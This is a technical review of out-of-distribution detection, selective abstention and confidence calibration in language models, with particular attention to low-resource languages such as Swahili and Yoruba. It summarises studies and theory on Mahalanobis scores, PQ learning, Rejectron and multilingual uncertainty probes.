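Perplexity is hard to compare across languages because it is an average per token. Suppose a word has a probability of one in a million. Its perplexity is 1,000 if the tokenizer splits it into two tokens, but 4.6 if it is split into nine, as GPT-5's tokenizer does with an average Amharic word. The Amharic word would look far more familiar, even though it is equally improbable.

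In text generation, the "classes" are the tokens that might come next, so a developer can compute the maximum probability or the energy at each position and average it over the text. The Mahalanobis distance requires a single list of features for the whole text, and methods differ in how they produce that list.

### From news summaries to large models

Ren and colleagues averaged the features of all the tokens in a text, then measured the Mahalanobis distance between this average and the typical average in the training data. They did this for both the input and the output in summarisation and translation. They also used the detector for *selective generation*, in which a system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor.

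In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) compared this method with others on PEGASUS, an older summarisation model trained here on BBC articles. The table gives AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar text, and the averages also include a fourth, another collection of news articles.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Average AUROC | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
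| Perplexity of the output | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 63% |
| Entropy of the output | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 56% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 40% |
| AP-OOD on the input | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5% |

Perplexity did worse than chance at identifying CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, and barely better than chance on the other news collection. This may be because a model can assign a very high probability to stock phrases such as "All images are copyrighted". The Mahalanobis distance identified chat dialogues almost perfectly but had trouble with CNN articles, which are much more similar to BBC articles.

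Hofmann and colleagues attribute part of that trouble to averaging token features. In a toy example, each familiar text has one token with features near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so the distance can't separate the two kinds of text even though no token of one resembles a token of the other. AP-OOD instead learns several directions in the feature space and computes a weighted average for each, giving more weight to tokens whose features point that way.

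The improvement was smaller in English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD lowered the miss rate from 77% to 70%. Most unfamiliar inputs still went undetected.

These methods also need a training set from which to compute typical features. Computing them is easy for a model adapted to one collection of BBC articles, but Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, consider it impractical for a general language model because the corpus is often secret and, even when it is public, processing all of it would take too much computation. A small sample could misrepresent such varied text.

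Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the average training features with a point calculated from the model's parameters, at which the probabilities of all tokens are as close to equal as possible. They also measured how far the features would have to move before a different token became the most likely, and averaged each score over the steps of the model's reply. On common-sense questions with a small Llama model, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.63 for perplexity, 0.66 for the score based on the calculated point and 0.69 for the distance to other tokens.

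These gains are modest, and they are in predicting wrong answers rather than detecting unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the questions were unlike the training data. In large models, OOD scores have thus partly become another kind of confidence score.

### Identifying the language

A developer who worries mainly about low-resource languages can check for them directly with language identification software, which is fast, takes little compute, and doesn't need access to the language model. An application could then answer in languages where its developers have measured good accuracy and pass other messages to a person.

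The weak point is the software's list of languages. *CocoonBench* (2026) reports that a widely used version of the fastText identifier recognises 176 languages and is about 96.5% accurate on its developers' own test. Those 176 languages are about 2% of the 8,168 that Massoud and Ahmadi scored. Any label that the identifier gives to a message in another language is wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't include these errors, because a test with the same labels contains no such messages.

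When language identifiers mislabel text, they often choose a larger language. *CHALIS* (2026) describes pairs of "cousin" languages, such as Czech and Slovak, whose speakers often understand each other. Some sentences are correct in both, such as *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"). Earlier audits of web text found that mistaking a smaller language for its larger cousin was among the most frequent errors. *ConLID* (2025) found that most of its identifier's errors on poorly recognised languages involved a high-resource language. The identifier mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, for 15 other languages.

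These errors defeat the purpose of the check. If a message is in an unlisted language that resembles Spanish, the identifier may label it "Spanish" and let it pass as a well-covered input. The developer could require the identifier to be confident in its label, but the identifier, like the language model, can be confidently wrong on languages missing from its training data.

A language identifier is still useful for the languages on its list, since it lets a developer measure accuracy and set thresholds separately for Swahili and English. It doesn't help with rare facts, because a question about an obscure village school may be written in ordinary English.

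### Looking up word sequences in the corpus

When a training corpus is public, a developer can check whether it contains the words in a question. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama, a family of open models whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are also public.

The researchers built a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range to search, much like looking up a word in a dictionary. Even with 1.3 trillion positions, this takes only about 40 halvings. For each question and answer, they counted how often its sequences of one to five tokens occur in the corpus.

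The counts alone predicted correct answers poorly. For questions asked without a source text, counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6, and the model's own token probabilities always did better. The researchers then trained small decision trees to separate right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

| Question set | Four-token sequences missing from the corpus | Five-token sequences missing | Accuracy with token probabilities alone | Accuracy with counts added |
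|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 15% | 32% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 21% | 44% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 9% | 25% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

Only NQ-Open shows a large gain, and it is less impressive than it looks. A simple cut-off on token probabilities reached 64.2% there, and results varied greatly between random splits of the data. Some of the gain also came from the counts helping to catch answers in which the model had only written "Q:". Those answers repeated the format of the prompt, a fault that has little to do with rare knowledge.

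Nearly half of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open never occur in the corpus, yet many of them are ordinary wording, such as "asked king to send him". Models routinely handle wording they have never seen, so a missing sequence is weak evidence that a question is too unfamiliar to answer.

Exact matching would probably work even less well for low-resource languages. A Swahili question about photosynthesis may match almost nothing in a corpus that contains thousands of English explanations of photosynthesis. Zhang and colleagues note that their counts do not include paraphrases and synonyms. Translations are a more extreme case of the same problem.

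### Rejecting inputs on which classifiers disagree

A method that may decline to answer can guarantee few errors even outside the training support, where no method can guarantee correct answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved this for any covariate shift in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their framework is called *PQ learning*, after the training distribution $P$ and the distribution $Q$ encountered in use.

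The learner receives $n$ examples from $P$ with correct answers and $n$ inputs from $Q$ without answers. It then produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to answer. If $f$ is the correct rule, two quantities measure the result:

$$\text{rej}_P=P_{x\sim P}(x\notin S), \qquad \text{err}_Q=P_{x\sim Q}\big(x\in S \text{ and } h(x)\neq f(x)\big)$$

A method *PQ-learns* a class of yes-or-no rules if, given enough examples, it satisfies

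$$\text{rej}_P+\text{err}_Q\le\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every correct rule in the class. The definition limits rejections only for familiar inputs, because sometimes the right response is to reject everything that comes from $Q$. The error rate $\text{err}_Q$ is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. If a system answers a tenth of its inputs and $\text{err}_Q$ is 2%, its selective error is 20%.

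For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training answers are "yes" for 20 and 30, and "no" for 10 and 40. Every interval that fits these answers gives "yes" between 20 and 30 and "no" below 10 or above 40. The intervals disagree only between 10 and 20 and between 30 and 40. A system that rejects inputs in those two ranges will make no errors. But if every input it receives after training is between 31 and 39, it will reject them all.

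The case where all the training answers are "no" is harder, because the unknown interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training numbers. Rejecting every gap would prevent errors but would also reject nearly all familiar inputs. The learner can instead look at the new inputs, reject only the gaps that contain more than $k$ of them, and answer "no" everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most $k$ errors on those inputs. It therefore needs unlabelled inputs from $Q$ to decide which gaps to reject.

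The general algorithm, called Rejectron, follows the same idea:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs.

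The correct rule also fits the training examples, so it is one of the classifiers the search can find. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the search would continue, so few errors can remain when the search stops. The method rarely rejects familiar inputs, because the classifiers agree on every training example. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

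Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron achieves $\text{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*$ and $\text{err}_Q\le2\varepsilon^*$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. With $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 examples, the limits for intervals are 13% for rejections and 26% for errors. With a million examples, they are about 1.5% and 3%.

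Apart from the logarithm, the limit shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. When training and use have the same distribution, the error of ordinary learning can shrink in proportion to $d/n$, and halving it then takes only about twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no PQ learner can beat $\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than a constant factor. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the formula would require about 25 trillion labelled examples to limit rejections to 10%, so it provides no useful guarantee for a large neural network.

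### How many inputs a PQ learner may reject

The number of rejections in use depends on how far the inputs have changed:

$$\text{rej}_Q\le\text{rej}_P+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This is because we can produce an input from $Q$ by drawing one from $P$ and replacing it in a fraction $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ of cases. The system rejects the result only if it would have rejected the original input or the input was replaced.

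In the earlier example, Swahili makes up 1% of the data and 50% of the requests in use, and the total variation distance is 0.49. The system could therefore reject nearly half of all requests and still satisfy the bound. A second bound is better when the supports overlap. If no input is more than $\Lambda$ times as common in use as in training, then $\text{rej}_Q\le\Lambda\,\text{rej}_P$. Here $\Lambda$ is 50, so a system that rejects 0.1% of familiar requests rejects at most 5% of the requests in use.

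If the training data contain no Swahili and every request after deployment is in Swahili, the supports are disjoint and the distance is 1. The first bound then allows the system to reject everything, and the second doesn't apply. PQ learning still guarantees few errors, but a system can meet that guarantee by rejecting every request. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where unequal rejections would cause harm.

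### Testing a whole set of inputs

A developer deciding whether to launch an assistant in a new country may want a single verdict on all the expected requests. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a learner that either accepts the new inputs as a whole and supplies a classifier, or rejects them all. With high probability, any classifier it supplies must have a low error rate on the new inputs, and it must accept if they have the same distribution as the training inputs.

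This is an easier goal than PQ learning. Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms for several simple kinds of classifier, under strong assumptions about the training inputs. When no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee also depends on $\lambda$, an unknown quantity from the theory of domain adaptation. It is the lowest total error that one classifier in the class can have on both sets of inputs. Klivans and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable.

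Their algorithms could reject a set of inputs because of a tiny, harmless change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents versions that accept moderate changes. For several of these classes, it also gives the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) propose a more practical test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They write that Rejectron is hard to use because it handles only yes-or-no questions, needs an impractically large training set at each step, and has no safeguard against overfitting. Their method, Detectron, trains new classifiers to match the original one on the training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new inputs. It then does the same with a fresh sample of familiar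 inputs. If the classifiers disagree with the original much more on the new inputs than on the familiar ones, the training data probably don't determine the answers for the new inputs. On images and tables of data, Detectron outperformed earlier tests, especially with as few as ten new inputs.

Detecting disagreement among classifiers is better than detecting unfamiliarity, because it doesn't flag a new kind of input on which all the classifiers agree. An assistant could in principle answer a Swahili request for the time if every model that fits its training data would interpret the request the same way. But training many versions of a large language model to disagree would take a lot of compute.

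Language models also make many decisions in a row, one for each token or action. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to such sequences. The system follows one policy, a rule for choosing the next action, and compares it with a small set of others that fit the same demonstrations. It stops at the first step where any of them would act differently. The number of comparison policies needed does not grow with the length of the task. If the situations in use don't overlap at all with those in training, the system has to stop even with unlimited demonstrations.

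### Impossibility results for detectors

The detectors based on energy or feature distance lack PQ learners' advantage of seeing the new inputs before use. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether a method that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones of every kind.

If some inputs can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source, familiar examples alone are not enough to learn the best detector. A detector can avoid all errors on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or all errors on unfamiliar inputs by flagging everything, but it cannot do both when the two sources overlap. The best compromise depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how they are distributed, and familiar examples contain no information about either.

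Detection can also be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap might be a familiar kind that the sample missed or an unfamiliar kind. Fang and colleagues prove that no method can learn to tell these apart in general if its detectors have a finite VC dimension and can classify infinitely many inputs as familiar. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for success.

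Limiting the length of text makes the number of possible texts finite, but the AUROC version of the theorem still applies to finite sets above a certain size. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ texts of 20 tokens, which is far above that size for any practical model.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They confirm that separate supports are not enough, even with no limit on the number of training examples. But if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ always separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a detector can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results when the supports are separate and the probabilities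 change smoothly from one input to the next.

These conditions may explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar inputs tend to be very different from the familiar ones, such as chat dialogues among news articles. The number of examples needed can still be a problem. Dividing each of 50 features into ten steps gives $10^{50}$ regions to cover, although real features usually vary in far fewer ways.

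### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Feature-based scores measure whether the model's internal numbers are unusual, and probability-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs might confidently label an aeroplane a cat, because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs.

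Most of their experiments used images. They trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.54, because the network's training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores based on logits or probabilities had an average miss rate above 60%.

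The opposite error also occurred with ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, where the model is rightly unsure which one to name. Scores based on uncertainty could barely separate these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Larger models reduced the problem only slowly. To find the best separation the features allowed, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which an ordinary detector can't do. Even with the largest model, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of photographs. Selecting the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but features that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image often made another harder to detect.

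They also tested two popular remedies that use examples of unfamiliar inputs. One trains the model to be unsure about such examples. This improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. The other adds an extra class for "anything else". In one experiment, a model learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

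Perplexity seems to escape this criticism, since it measures directly how probable a text is. But whether an input is likely to be unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

Perplexity estimates only how probable a text is among familiar inputs. A long, detailed question from a typical user may be improbable simply because it is detailed, and it would be even less probable from any other source.

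The critique included one test on text. Li and colleagues trained BART, a language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. Scores based on uncertainty identified few of the new inputs as unfamiliar, with miss rates above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI.

The SNLI result can also be read more favorably. SNLI uses sentences about photographs, but the task and its three labels are the same, so BART may well have answered many of the questions correctly. Accepting those questions is a failure if the goal is to detect where they came from, but it could be the right decision if the goal is to avoid errors. The experiments show that the scores are poor evidence of an input's origin, but provide less evidence about how well the scores would prevent wrong answers from a large language model.

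### Unfamiliar languages and familiar wording

Li and colleagues recommend deciding whether the goal is to detect a change in the inputs or to cope with it. They argue that coping is often better for a covariate shift. For example, a hospital wants its software to read scans from a new machine correctly, not merely warn that they are new.

Questions in low-resource languages are usually unfamiliar inputs that a model should ideally still answer. A Swahili question about the capital of France, for example, has the same answer as the English question. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar languages could therefore do more harm than good. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 82.9% of the Igbo questions in Global MMLU correctly. At that accuracy, blocking 1,000 such questions would prevent 171 errors but withhold 829 correct answers. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile only if an abstention does less than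 about 17% as much harm as an error. For Swahili, with an accuracy of 89.2%, the limit is about 11%.

There are exceptions, such as *saa moja*, where a literal reading gives the wrong hour. A useful check would flag that request and let the question about France through. Both are in Swahili, so the check can't tell them apart by language alone.

Rare facts cause the opposite problem. "When did the village school open?" consists of common words in a common pattern. Its perplexity is low and its features are probably typical, since the corpus contains many similar questions, but the corpus lacks the fact needed to answer it. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would tend to accept this question even though the model can't answer it, while flagging the Swahili question that the model can answer.

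The case for detection is stronger when the system has no sensible way to respond to an unfamiliar input. If a program that sorts bank customers' requests into 59 categories receives a recipe, every category is wrong, so flagging the recipe loses no correct answer. An assistant that writes free text is seldom in that position, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of answers.

### What counts as familiar

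Hofmann and colleagues define an input as out-of-distribution if its probability under the training distribution is below some small number. This definition is clear for a model trained on a known set of BBC articles, but much harder to apply to a general language model, whose developer may not disclose the training text. An outside researcher then can't tell whether a Wolof proverb or a chemistry exam was part of it. Even the developer knows only which texts the crawler collected, and has to choose how improbable a text must be to count as unfamiliar.

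Training in several stages also makes it harder to define an unfamiliar input. A model's pretraining data may include a lot of Swahili while its post-training data includes almost no Swahili instructions. A Swahili request would then be familiar relative to the pretraining data but unfamiliar relative to the post-training data.

A developer can avoid this question by comparing new inputs with the questions used to test the system instead of with its training text. The developer always has those questions, and if new inputs differ from them, the measured accuracy and any certified error rate may no longer apply, though the model's answers may still be right. If a Detectron-style test showed that this month's requests differ from the test questions, the developer could collect correct answers for a few hundred of the requests and measure the accuracy again while the system kept answering.

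## Whether confidence scores can be trusted in low-resource languages

Abstention helps a Swahili speaker only if the model's confidence scores are lower for its wrong Swahili answers than for its right ones. Views differ on whether this holds in languages with little training text. One view is that a model learns to detect its errors from the same text it learns facts from, so the scores are unreliable in the languages where people need them most. The other is that a model represents uncertainty in much the same way in every language, so a developer could train a detector for it on French text and then use it on Swahili.

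Confidence scores in a low-resource language may be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. Discrimination matters more, because a new threshold can make up for scores that are all too low or too high, but not for scores that often rank wrong answers above right ones.

### Abstention and confidence outside English

*MlingConf* (2024) examined confidence scores in several languages. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) later published the first study of multilingual abstention, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They applied methods developed for English to machine-translated questions in eight high-resource and seven low-resource languages, including Bengali, Nepali and Telugu. They measured *abstain accuracy*, the share of questions that a system either answers correctly or declines when its answer would have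 been wrong.

The multilingual model Aya-13B had abstain accuracy up to 12.8 points lower in low-resource languages on a knowledge test, and up to 20.5 points lower on a common-sense test. Its stated confidence was useless in those languages because it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

But abstain accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. A system that declines every question scores 70% if 30% of its answers would have been right, but 10% if 90% would have been right. On the knowledge test, GPT-4's stated confidence gave a higher abstain accuracy in the low-resource languages (48.7%) than in the high-resource ones (43.2%). The drops in abstain accuracy are therefore poor evidence about the confidence signal itself.

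In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration and discrimination separately in eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for four of them on a professionally translated version of MMLU, with averages over 14 non-English languages.

| Model | ECE in English | ECE in other languages | AUROC in English | AUROC in other languages |
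|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 points | 23.1 points | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 20.7 points | 26.8 points | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 points | 21.2 points | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 points | 13.7 points | 0.82 | 0.73 |

AUROC was lower outside English in all eight families, and calibration was worse in seven. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages, up from 29 for Qwen2.5. The calibration gap between English and other languages nearly disappeared in Qwen3, but the AUROC gap did not shrink. Broader training may have corrected the general level of the scores without making them better at distinguishing errors from correct answers.

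Scarce training text explains little of LLaMA3's poor calibration on this test. Excluding English, its average ECE was 23.8 points in high-resource languages and 23.0 in low-resource ones, a group that here includes Arabic and Hindi. However, on a reading test in 122 languages, confidence scores tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better in languages with a larger share of the web. The rank correlation between that share and AUROC was 0.66.

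But AUROC can fall on a multiple-choice test simply because a model knows fewer answers. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options. Its accuracy is then $a=k+(1-k)/4$. Suppose also that its scores perfectly separate what it knows from what it guesses. Lucky guesses still get the same scores as unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}=\frac{k}{a}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{k}{a}\right)=\frac76-\frac{1}{6a}$$

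Applied to LLaMA3's results, this gives a ceiling for each language.

| Language | Accuracy | Measured AUROC | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| German | 44.4% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 0.58 | 0.56 |

In Swahili and Yoruba, LLaMA3's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its limited knowledge allowed. (They could slightly exceed this ceiling in Yoruba because a model can sometimes rule out one option without being able to identify the answer.) The German and Hindi results are better evidence of a weak signal because they fall further below the ceiling than the English result does.

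In Yoruba, too, confidence scores were fairly well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. LLaMA3's ECE was only 8 points, much lower than its 26 in German, because its low confidence matched its low accuracy.

### Post-training and stated confidence

Post-training can make a model more confident in a language without making it more accurate. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three small open models on instructions and example answers in high-resource languages, then tested them on Global MMLU in 42 languages. In Yoruba, which the instruction data did not include, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same.

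They also tried *label smoothing*, which changes the target that the model learns from. Training normally aims for a probability of 1 for the correct token. With a smoothing rate $\beta$ and $K$ possible tokens, the target for token $y$ becomes

$$q(y)=(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[y=\text{correct}]+\frac{\beta}{K}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target probability for the correct token is about 0.9. The table gives averages over the 42 languages for two of the models, each with one of the instruction datasets.

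| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | Before instruction tuning | 32.6% | 5.1 points |
| | After instruction tuning | 37.2% | 31.7 points |
| | With label smoothing | 37.0% | 4.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Before instruction tuning | 43.1% | 2.3 points |
| | After instruction tuning | 44.0% | 7.3 points |
| | With label smoothing | 44.1% | 3.8 points |

Smoothing removed most of the damage without using any data from low-resource languages, so confidence seems to carry over between languages more easily than knowledge does. Huang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the more confident models had become worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

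In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 versions of open models in English and six other languages. They found that instruction tuning generally made confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated, at least for token probabilities and for agreement between repeated answers. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, verbal hedges such as "probably", and stated percentages.

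Confidence scores were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French, and language still mattered after adjusting for accuracy. All seven languages have plenty of text, so scarcity can't be the only cause of the English advantage. A focus on English in training could be another cause.

People also interpret hedges differently in different languages. When native speakers rated how confident an AI model seemed, Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain phrases higher than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain phrases lower than English speakers did. A literal translation of "I'm fairly sure" may therefore mislead users even if the underlying confidence score is right.

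### Turkic languages and a change of text

Models tend to be less certain in languages they know poorly. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tested 11 models on eight Turkic languages, some of them in two scripts, with English and Russian for comparison. Accuracy in a language tended to be lower when a model's average uncertainty about the next token was higher (a correlation of −0.49). Accuracy correlated slightly more strongly, at −0.54, with how much that uncertainty varied from question to question.

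This is evidence against the view that models become less uncertain where they have less knowledge. But the study compared whole languages, and a system that abstains has to identify which of its Kazakh answers are wrong. The study did not test whether a model's answers were correct more often when its confidence was higher.

Galyukshev and Alimova used the variation in uncertainty to help estimate a model's accuracy in a new language without an answer key. Combined with a tokenizer statistic and the model's English and Russian scores, this measure explained 75% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 73% when it was left out. The estimates were off by 7.7 points on average and tended to be too high for the lowest-resource languages, where an overestimate could do the most harm.

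A change in the kind of text can weaken abstention too. In *To Predict or Not to Predict* (2026), Khallaf and Sharoff trained a small classifier on five languages to judge whether a sentence is hard to read. When it abstained on the 10% of sentences with the least certain predictions, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.81 to 0.85. The gain was smaller on other collections of text, including some in languages absent from the training data, and abstention based on distance from the training data sometimes made the results worse.

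The more robust scores came from running the classifier 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, then averaging its probabilities. This took about 13 times as long as a single run. The new collections differed in both the language and the source of the text, so the loss may not be due to language alone. The classifier was also much smaller than current language models, and most of the languages were well resourced.

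### A probe trained in French

The strongest evidence for a signal of uncertainty shared across languages comes from inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Earlier studies found that the middle layers represent meaning similarly across languages, while the last layers are more specific to the output language. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) tested whether a probe trained to predict errors in one language also worked in others.

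Their probe works like the simple one described earlier, but it reads a weighted average of all $L$ layers. With $h_\ell$ for the numbers at layer $\ell$, and with $w$, $v$ and $b$ set by training, it calculates

$$\alpha_\ell=\frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}e^{w_k}},\qquad \bar h=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell h_\ell,\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot\bar h+b)}}$$

The researchers trained the probe in French and applied it without changes to five other languages. They also trained a separate probe in each of those languages for comparison. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on short open-ended questions, with the probe reading the last token of the answer.

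| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained in that language | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 12 points |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 20 points |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 22 points |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 24 points |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 16 points |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 16 points |

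Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that a probe's discrimination falls with linguistic distance from its training language. The pattern is loose, since the French probe did better in Russian than in English. The probes trained in each language are more informative about the dispute. The Japanese-trained probe reached 0.87 in Japanese, although the model knew fewer answers in Japanese than in French. The signal was therefore present in Japanese, but the French probe detected it poorly.

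They also conclude that calibration depends on how close the model's accuracy in the new language is to its accuracy in French. A probe learns how often answers are right in its training language, and its scores become too high when answers are right less often. If the share of correct answers changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else changes, Bayes' rule gives the corrected score $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

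On questions from Global MMLU, accuracy was 27% in French and 22% in Russian. That difference alone should lower a score of 50% to 43%, and no score should change by more than about 7 points. Yet the French probe's expected calibration error rose from 16 points in French to 42 in Russian, so most of that increase must have another cause.

A confidence score can also have a good AUROC if it reflects only how hard the question is, regardless of the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated such a score in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, and it was almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.83. Question difficulty may also explain part of the French probe's success, because a version that used only the question, before the model had answered, still reached 0.73 in French. Such a score can help a system decline hard questions, but it can't detect an unexpected error on an easy one.

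Zhou and colleagues also found that, in most languages other than English, confidence scores were best calibrated in the later middle layers and became worse towards the output. Averaging the better layers for each language reduced LLaMA3's ECE from 22 to 6 points and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. For Aya, the same method halved the ECE but left AUROC unchanged. The method needs access to the model's internals and some labelled questions in each language.

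These findings show that a model can have a usable signal even when the confidence scores at its output are poor. The evidence is much weaker for languages with little text, because all six languages in the French probe experiment are well resourced. Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse in languages that are less common in the training data. Both studies also used much smaller models than the leading ones of 2026.

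### Reasoning in English

Even if a model's internal signal of uncertainty is intact, it may be lost when the model writes in a language it handles badly. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine confidence methods in 22 languages, including low-resource ones, using models that reasoned at length before answering multiple-choice questions. Prompting the models to reason in English, while leaving the questions in the original language, substantially improved the confidence scores in low-resource languages and closed the gap with high-resource ones.

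They conclude that comprehension of low-resource languages is "largely intact" and that the weak point is generation. Only the language of the reasoning had changed, so a model that misunderstood a Yoruba question would still have misunderstood it when reasoning in English, and its confidence would probably have remained unreliable.

Writing in Yoruba would hurt the scores for two likely reasons. Token probabilities in Yoruba reflect uncertainty about spelling and wording as well as about the answer. The model may also reason less well in Yoruba. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that a long chain of reasoning before the answer greatly improved the stated confidence of DeepSeek R1-32B, and a model that reasons badly in Yoruba would lose some of that benefit.

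Token probabilities worked best as a confidence measure in smaller models, while stated confidence worked best in larger ones. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated, but they tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

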